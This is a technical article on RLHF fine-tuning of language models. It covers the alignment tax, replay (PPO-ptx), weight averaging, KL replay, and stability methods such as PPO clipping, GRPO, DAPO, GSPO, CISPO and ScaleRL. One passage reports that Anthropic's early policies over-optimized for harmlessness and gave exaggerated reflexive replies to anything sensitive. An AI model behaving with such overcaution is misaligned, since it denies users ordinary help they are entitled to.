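Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for losses like InstructGPT's, in which training a model to be helpful and harmless lowers its scores on capability benchmarks. OpenAI's remedy was to mix data from earlier training into the current training, a method known as replay. It worked better than a stronger drift penalty, and developers still use versions of it. But most of the evidence on RLHF itself comes from 2022 and 2023 and from models that are now obsolete.

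### InstructGPT, 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pretrained model, in three stages, using versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model with six billion parameters learned from every pair in these rankings by minimizing

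−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, it predicts that preference with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

In the third stage, PPO trained the policy to raise the reward model's score on 31,000 customer prompts, using 256,000 sampled answers. The KL penalty was measured against the supervised model and had a coefficient of β = 0.02.

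The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the largest GPT-3. But training with PPO alone lowered several benchmark scores. The table gives scores for the largest model when each prompt included a few solved examples. PPO-ptx is the version with replay.

| Test | Type of answer | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
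|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | Written | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | Written | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue | Written | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French–English translation | Written | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC, what a pronoun refers to | Written | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | Choice | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
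| RTE, whether a conclusion follows | Choice | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST, positive or negative tone | Choice | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

Some of the losses came from supervised training rather than RL. The supervised model had already lost five points on HellaSwag and almost five on translation. On DROP without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so supervised training accounts for most of that loss. The comparison is only approximate, because the RL runs started from a different supervised model. The one in the table had trained for 16 passes over the contractors' answers, while the one used for RL had trained for two, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in.

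PPO's losses also depend on the type of answer. Scores fell by between 7 and 18 points on all five tests that require the model to write an answer. On the three choice tests, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed options, one score fell by three points, one didn't change and one rose. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a change in style. For example, the expected answer to a DROP question about which age group had the second most people is "25 to 44". DROP is scored by word overlap, so a model that replies "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people" gets about half marks for a correct answer. Contractors who rate answers for helpfulness may well prefer the full sentence. But style can hardly explain the loss on HellaSwag, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how much of the other losses it explains.

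### Adding pretraining text to the objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the penalized objective J(π):

J_ptx(π) = J(π) + γ · E[log π(z)]

The new term is the ordinary pretraining objective. In it, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, log π(z) is the log probability the policy gives that passage, and γ scales the term. For each small batch, the program computes the gradients of the RL and pretraining terms, multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ, and adds the two before updating the weights. Ouyang and colleagues used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining passages for every sampled answer.

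With this term, the largest model matched or beat GPT-3 on SQuADv2, QuAC, HellaSwag and RTE when the prompts included solved examples. Its translation score regained about ten of the thirteen points it had lost. Its DROP score without solved examples rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, still far below GPT-3's 27.5. The contractors' preferences hardly changed.

They also tested whether a larger β could prevent the losses. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ set to zero, they raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. They measured drift from the original GPT-3 in these runs, so an unsuitable reference model does not explain the failure. By contrast, a γ of 20 or more restored the scores on both tests for the same model, with a small drop in reward.

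The KL penalty and the pretraining term act on different text. The KL penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. The reward is supposed to change those answers, so a large β blocks the intended improvement. The penalty also does little to protect the model's ability in French, since more than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English. The pretraining term does little to limit changes in the answers to customers, but it penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, some of which is French.

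The correction from replay also grows as the model forgets. Suppose a word in a French passage had a probability of 0.5 before RL and has 0.05 now. If no training prompt leads to that word, the KL penalty for the change is zero. But when the passage comes up in replay, the gradient of log π with respect to the word's logit is one minus the word's probability. This gradient was 0.5 before RL and is 0.95 now, so replay pushes the logit up nearly twice as strongly.

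Models trained with replay still needed the KL penalty. Contractors rated their answers poorly when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. Replay also did not prevent forgetting indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Mixing pretraining data into PPO, a method called PPO-ptx, also reduced the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the largest model, PPO alone raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 25 to 75 percent, while PPO-ptx raised it to 69 percent. On the smallest model, PPO alone raised it from 19 to 52 percent, and PPO-ptx raised it to only 29 percent. This is probably because the pretraining data contains the same misconceptions, and training the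 model to keep predicting that data preserves them.

### Anthropic's larger models gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, without mixing in pretraining data. They then averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks, including school science questions, trivia and HellaSwag. The small models' averages fell, some of them severely. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed level when it did. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models that had already been trained on code.

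InstructGPT's results do not fit the explanation that Bai and colleagues lean towards, which is model size. They cite earlier evidence that larger networks forget less. From GPT-3 to plain PPO, InstructGPT's smallest, middle and largest models lost 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points on SQuADv2 with solved examples, and 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points on translation. The largest, which lost the most on both, has 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model. OpenAI used the same six-billion-parameter reward model for all three, which complicates the comparison because the largest policy trained against a reward model much smaller than itself.

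The training data also differed. Bai and colleagues did not first train their models to imitate human answers, a stage that can lower scores by itself, as it did for InstructGPT's supervised model. They also point out that people gave their feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models. The comparisons therefore suited the large policies better than the small ones, which had to learn from judgments about text unlike their own. This could explain some of the difference between the small and large models.

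The choice of tests probably explains more. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were multiple choice, and InstructGPT had mostly kept its scores on tests that offered a choice of answers. Anthropic's large models beat their starting point on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer. Anthropic's multiple-choice prompts also listed the options, which Bai and colleagues found helped large models and hurt small ones. A model that has learned to follow instructions may understand such a prompt better, which would explain why the gains disappeared once solved examples made the format clear to every model.

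The two teams' results still conflict on HellaSwag, the only capability benchmark that both used. Plain PPO lowered InstructGPT's score, while RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models. Neither team varied model size, data and test format separately, so the difference remains unexplained. The Anthropic result shows that RLHF without replay does not always lower multiple-choice scores, but it is little evidence about translation or reading comprehension, where InstructGPT's scores fell most.

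Anthropic's models also had a problem that good benchmark averages did not show. Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to over-optimization for harmlessness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well. To collect the harmlessness data, they had also asked people to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a bad request. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the RL stage.

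### Averaging the weights, 2023

Replay requires the pretraining data, which few people outside the original developer have. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a remedy that needs only two sets of weights, θ_0 from before RLHF and θ from after it:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_0 + α · θ

The average equals the old model when α = 0 and the new model when α = 1. Averaging weight by weight produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either original.

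A simple calculation shows why averaging the old and new weights might help. Suppose that the loss on old tasks rises with the square of the distance from the old weights, while the reward rises in proportion to that distance. The model halfway between the old and new ones then has half of the reward gain and only a quarter of the damage. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, which they prove for a much simplified classifier. The two models partly rely on different features of the input, and the average can use both sets, so it fails less often. This works best where the old and new tasks have a lot in common, which Lin and colleagues expect in the early layers of the network. When they averaged only the first 8 of 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

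Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, using a simpler method than PPO. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model was trained to imitate that answer. They repeated this for ten rounds. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then got worse. They compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and averaging the weights from before and after training. Every remedy reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. Averaging also beat the KL penalty in separate PPO runs with the penalty's strength, β, set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

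The researchers replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that the sample was too small, so some abilities may hardly have appeared in it. By their token counts, it contained 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13 percent.

They recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduced forgetting without any loss of alignment. By their formula, a model with α = 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change made by RLHF. Either the reward rises very steeply close to the old weights, or their experiments used the reverse definition of α. A refined version, which chooses a separate α for each third of the network, slightly improved two published seven-billion-parameter chat models. For Zephyr-7B-β, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own rose from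 8.1 to 9.3 percent, the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The improvements for the other model were mostly smaller.

### Replay in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's extra term is still in use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, included it in the RL stage of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and called it the PTX loss in the model's 2025 technical report. OpenAI computed the term on passages drawn at random from the pretraining data, whereas Moonshot used high-quality examples selected by hand. Moonshot wanted to keep the model from forgetting this material and from overfitting to the limited range of tasks in its RL training. A hand-picked set can protect abilities that a random sample would seldom cover, but the developer has to decide in advance which abilities to protect.

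The most systematic recent tests come from Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*. All their experiments use supervised fine-tuning on the new task, so they show what replay can do in general but don't test it with RL. They minimize

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

and compare two versions of the replay loss. One is the pretraining loss, as in PPO-ptx. The other is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which measures how far the model's predictions on the replayed text have moved from those of a frozen copy. This is a drift penalty like the one in RLHF, but with the two distributions in the opposite order and on general text instead of the answers to training prompts.

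The source of the replayed text also varies. A language model can write text that resembles its training data, so the frozen copy can generate the replay set. In a small demonstration, a model with two million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in sequence. Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones, but the model forgot none of them when it was also trained on replay text it had generated itself.

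In a more realistic test, a 205-million-parameter model was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL version forgot least, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The pretraining loss was only slightly worse. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

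The choice of loss mattered much more in their only experiment with a model of practical size. They used about 200,000 examples to teach Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by the average score on three benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so for replay they used either pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, or text that Llama produced when given only the marker that opens a document. The KL version almost eliminated forgetting with both kinds of data. Using the pretraining loss on OLMo's data caused more forgetting than no replay.

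This is probably because the pretraining loss trains the model to imitate whatever text it receives, so unfamiliar text amounts to a second new task. The KL loss only trains the model to predict the text as it did before, so the text need not match the original data closely. On self-generated text, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL loss gives a less noisy gradient because it compares the whole distribution over the next token instead of using only the sampled token.

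### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Replay works only if the model has room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million parameters. They pretrained models of this size on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and a strong replay penalty kept such models from reaching the target performance in Spanish.

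Larger models therefore forgot less, as Bai and colleagues expected, but forgetting depends on how much capacity pretraining has left unused. Small commercial models may have little unused capacity, because developers now train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. This is uncertain, since most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and relied on size and pretraining loss to estimate unused capacity.

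The simplest alternative to replay is a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned six-million-parameter English models until all of them reached the same loss on Spanish, and found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting. Below a certain point, however, halving the rate doubled the number of steps with little further reduction in forgetting. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

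### What replay costs

By default, Marek and colleagues used one replayed sequence for every four new ones, which adds 25 percent to the training computation. The KL version must also run the frozen copy on the replayed text. If a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the model, the total overhead is about a third, plus the one-time computation needed to generate the text.

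InstructGPT replayed far more old text. It used eight passages for each of 256,000 answers, or about two million passages. If each passage filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, the total was about 4 billion tokens. GPT-3's pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second) on roughly 300 billion tokens, so replay at this scale would take about 50 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 for the whole PPO-ptx run, which suggests that most of its computing went to old text. OpenAI could easily supply this computing, since the whole run used less than 2 percent as much as pretraining.

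For everyone else, access to the data was the greater obstacle, and self-generated text seems to remove that problem. But a model writing freely produces mostly common kinds of text. An ability that appears in one document in a million will almost never appear in a replay set of a hundred thousand, so the penalty will not protect it directly. Three benchmarks of general knowledge would not show that the ability had been lost either.

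## Keeping each training step stable

The KL penalty and replay limit how far the model moves from its starting point over a whole training run. They do little to control any single update, and one oversized update can ruin a policy that was still close to its reference. RL algorithms therefore also limit how far each update moves the policy. The KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference model, which usually stays the same throughout the run. The update limit instead compares it with π_old, the version that generated the latest batch of answers, so the point of comparison changes with every new batch.

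Limiting each step does not limit the total drift. If one batch can raise a token's probability by at most 20 percent, a probability that starts at 0.01 can still exceed 0.5 after 22 batches, and a long run uses thousands.

### How PPO limits an update

Generating answers is slow, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. The system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates 8,192 answers at a time and makes 16 updates from them. Only the first update uses answers that the current policy generated, and by the last update the policy has already changed 15 times.

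To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

If π_old gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.3, the token appears in the batch only two-thirds as often as it should, and the ratio of 1.5 makes up for the shortage. But large ratios make the gradient noisy, and the optimizer could push a ratio very high on the strength of one sampled answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, deals with this by clipping the ratio:

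J_PPO = E[min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)]

The advantage A_t estimates how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at that point. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
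|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Rises |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Falls |

When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, it is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token has no effect on the update. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. If the probability has moved the wrong way, PPO still corrects it.

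*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is a constraint on the size of each policy change. An older algorithm, TRPO, enforced that constraint with more computation. The approximation is loose because all tokens depend on the same weights, so updates for other tokens can push a token's ratio past its limit. Clipping also doesn't limit the first update from a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1, and the size of that update depends on the learning rate.

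PPO calculates the advantage with a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. If it predicts 0.3 before a line of a solution and 0.8 after it, one estimate of the line's advantage is the difference, +0.5, even if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Another estimate subtracts 0.3 from the actual reward, which gives −0.3 if the answer is wrong and earns 0. PPO can mix the two estimates in any proportion. Ahmadian and colleagues varied this mix and got the best results from the actual reward alone.

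A value network takes a lot of memory and computation, since it is usually about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the network has to make accurate predictions at every token, but usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward.

### GRPO compares answers to the same prompt

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, removed the value network. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

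A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in answer i gets this advantage. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

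GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Lambert notes that it needs memory for two models, the policy and the reference, while PPO also needs memory for a value network. But GRPO usually samples many more answers per prompt.

Shao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers per question and scoring them with a trained reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. On CMATH, a Chinese test outside the RL training data, it rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent. They made only one update per batch, so the ratios were always 1 and clipping presumably did not affect these results. A low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, kept the steps small.

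### Biased averages and wasted prompts

GRPO's objective averages first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. An advantage of −0.58 lowers each token's score by 0.0029 in a 200-token answer, but by only 0.00029 in a 2,000-token answer. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. While DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may explain part of the increase in length.

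Dividing by the standard deviation causes another bias. If one of 64 answers to a question is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.124, compared with 0.5 if half are correct. GRPO therefore multiplies differences in reward about four times as much for the very hard question as for the evenly split one. The same happens for very easy questions.

Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, omits both divisions. They report that it used fewer tokens and kept the same reasoning performance. The second correction may matter little in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest published comparison of such choices, compared dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly.

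*DAPO* addresses the length problem by weighting every token in a prompt's answers equally. Its team made this and several other changes after a first run with plain GRPO brought the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B to only 30 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same model. The table shows the score after each further change.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
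|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The two changes with the largest effects are simple, though adding the changes in a different order might have given different gains. By default, the program gave the lowest reward to any answer over the length limit, so sound reasoning could earn the same reward as nonsense. The team first excluded these answers from the update. It later added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

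The largest gain came from replacing prompts whose attempts were all right or all wrong, since these contribute nothing to training. A policy that solves a problem 95 percent of the time will get all 16 attempts right 44 percent of the time. All-right prompts become more common as the policy improves, so each batch contains less useful information. *DAPO* keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with prompts that have both right and wrong answers. Khatri and colleagues instead dropped the uninformative prompts without replacing them, and permanently removed any prompt that the policy solved at least 90 percent of the time.

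### Entropy collapse

*DAPO* also reports entropy collapse, in which the policy became nearly deterministic early in training and gave almost identical answers to some prompts. GRPO learns by comparing a group of answers to the same prompt, so it can learn little when those answers are nearly the same.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the approximate change in entropy at one position in the text. Moving the logits changes the entropy by minus the covariance between each token's log probability and the change in its logit. An average policy-gradient update changes a token's logit by η · π(a) · A(a), where a is the token and η the step size. Therefore

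ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

If a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the common one earns a reward of 1 and the rare one 0, their advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. With a step size of 1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.071, which matches a direct calculation (from 0.50 to 0.43). If the rare token earns the reward instead, entropy rises by about as much. Entropy therefore falls when the policy already gives the rewarded token the higher probability, which is usually the case for a good model.

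According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms, so entropy kept falling. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tests the formula on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, from 11 runs that had not failed. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change. In wrong answers, a small fraction of the tokens accounted for most of the positive covariance, while in correct answers it was spread much more evenly.

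Clipping makes it harder for rare tokens to recover. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. The limit never restrains a token at 0.9, because its probability would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token then needs 16 batches instead of 22 to rise from 0.01 to above 0.5. The policy's entropy rose, and its answers became more varied.

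Two methods from Cui and colleagues act on the tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov restricts the updates for some of these tokens. KL-Cov instead penalizes them for moving away from the policy that generated the batch, as *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) explains. In *Two is better than one* (2026), the loss for such a token is

−ρ · A + β_cov · |log π − log π_old|

KL-Cov limits the size of each training step. Despite its name, it does not keep the policy near the reference model, and *Two is better than one* adds a separate penalty to do that.

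These methods help in some runs but do not always prevent collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, describes one in which Clip-Cov brought early gains but the answers later became extremely short. A run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy swung up and down. In other runs, low entropy coincided with real improvement.

Entropy by itself is therefore probably not worth optimizing. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting studies, in which some researchers warn against low entropy and others link it to better results. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy fell almost identically at each step in both, but models trained with the larger batch did much better on benchmarks. A sudden early collapse in entropy is a useful warning, but a gradual decline may only mean that the policy has learned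 which answers are right.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router network sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. This saves computation, but it can make PPO's ratios erratic. A tiny change to the weights can make the router choose a different expert, which abruptly changes the token's probability.

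*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a single update to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model changed about 10 percent of the experts used for the same answer. Under GRPO, such models could collapse, and resuming from an earlier checkpoint with new settings did not help. The team's first solution, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and made the new policy use them when calculating the ratios. GRPO then trained normally, but the method needed extra memory and communication and could restrict what the model learned.

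Their second solution, GSPO, gives the whole answer a single ratio:

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, GRPO gives them ratios of 2 and 0.5, but the two changes cancel in s. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004. For a 1,000-token answer, this still lets the probability of the whole answer rise by about half.

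Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. They say one sampled token per position is too little to correct for the difference between two distributions. GSPO's correction is also inexact. An exact one would use the full ratio, but they take the root because the full ratio varies too much with the length of the answer. In their experiment, GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, even though GRPO used Routing Replay. They interpret this as evidence that GRPO's gradient is mostly noisy.

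Khatri and colleagues found GSPO less reliable, and several of their runs suddenly diverged. An eight-billion-parameter model recovered when they restarted from a stable checkpoint, but Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts, stayed unstable after repeated restarts. They looked for a bug and found none. It is unclear why the two teams' results differed, because they used different models and training systems, and Khatri and colleagues needed clipping limits about ten times wider.

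Later work also suggests that one ratio per answer may be too coarse. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) cites evidence that the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens are the most useful for training, and calculates separate ratios for groups of tokens with similar entropy. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between stages of a long chain of reasoning. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that reduce the weight of extreme ratios gradually, so that no token or answer abruptly stops contributing to training.

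### When the generator and the trainer disagree

RL systems usually run the policy in two different programs. One is optimized for writing answers quickly, and the other calculates gradients. Even with identical weights, they perform the arithmetic slightly differently and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the ratio is

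ρ_t = π_train(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_gen(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_gen comes from the generating program and π_train from the training program. If π_gen gives a rare token a probability of 0.0010 and π_train gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 1.5 before any training has happened. With a positive advantage, clipping would then discard the token as if the policy had already moved too far.

Zheng and colleagues describe a common workaround in which the training program recalculates the old probabilities, so that both halves of the ratio come from the same program. But the answers still come from the generator's slightly different distribution, and the ratio no longer corrects for that. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO may not need the recalculation, since small errors matter less over a whole answer.

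Another approach is to make the programs' results match more closely. The errors are largest in the final layer, which produces the logits, so the Chinese developer MiniMax introduced the fix of calculating that layer with 32-bit precision in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues used this fix in early experiments, the estimated highest achievable pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

They dealt with the remaining differences by weighting each token by the ratio, up to a maximum. The update for each token then follows

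min(ρ_t, ρ_max) · A_t · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

with the weight treated as a fixed number. This loss, also from MiniMax, is called CISPO. Suppose that a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 and its advantage is positive. PPO's clipping gives this token no further influence, but CISPO gives it a weight of 2. The maximum prevents a few tokens from dominating the update, at the cost of some systematic error. Values of 4, 5 and 8 for the maximum worked about equally well, whereas the results with *DAPO*'s loss depended heavily on the exact clipping limit.

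The same weights also help with outdated answers. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 processors to generate answers and the other 16 to train, and let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead. The generators received the model's new parameters as soon as they were ready, even in the middle of an answer. This wasted less time than alternating between generation and training, and the answers were less outdated. The KL penalty also stabilized some of Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, so the two kinds of limit overlap somewhat in practice.

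### ScaleRL: higher ceilings and faster progress

Separate teams developed most of these methods on different models, so their reported gains are hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) to test them in a single setup. They compared individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours on an eight-billion-parameter model and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

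They describe each run with an S-shaped curve relating the pass rate R to the amount of computation C:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The pass rate was measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and results from the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

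The table gives fitted values for four runs. The last column shows how much of the possible gain each curve reaches by 4,000 GPU-hours.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling R_max | C_mid, GPU-hours | Share of gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 70% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 12% |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 15% |
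| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 48% |

A team with a small compute budget would reject the longer answers and the larger batch, because both slow early progress. With enough computation, both outperform the standard recipe. The larger model raises the performance limit most, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

The results for the algorithms are less clear. When Khatri and colleagues added changes to their baseline, the 32-bit final layer and the CISPO or GSPO loss raised the ceiling considerably. Dropping uninformative prompts also raised it. But when they removed any one of these from the full recipe, the ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02, and the main difference was in speed. For example, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 when *DAPO*'s loss replaced CISPO. This is plausibly because several of the choices prevent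 the same numerical problems, so any one of them is unnecessary with the others in place. For Scout, however, the 32-bit layer still helped within the full recipe.

The paper is inconsistent about how the method of handling outdated answers affects training. Its abstract lists the method among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix says it also changes the ceiling. In the paper's direct comparison of methods, the ceilings were similar and the speeds differed greatly.

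*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution about ceilings. It argues that the plateau usually appears late, beyond most training budgets. Before then, a simpler law, in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount, fits about equally well. That law has no ceiling, so a short run may not provide enough information to estimate one. Both laws predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the computation used for fitting, but their predictions for coding and planning were more variable. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts reached only about twice as far as the data for the eight-billion-parameter model and not quite three times as far for Scout.

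### Stability and general ability

Clipping, whole-answer ratios, Routing Replay, 32-bit precision and capped weights mainly keep a run from failing. They act only on answers to the training prompts, and each new batch resets the starting point for measuring change to the current policy, so a model could gradually lose its ability in French without ever exceeding a limit. They probably help general ability indirectly, because a policy that has collapsed into gibberish is likely to do badly at everything. Filtering prompts and correcting the length bias make training more efficient, but there is no obvious reason they would protect old skills.

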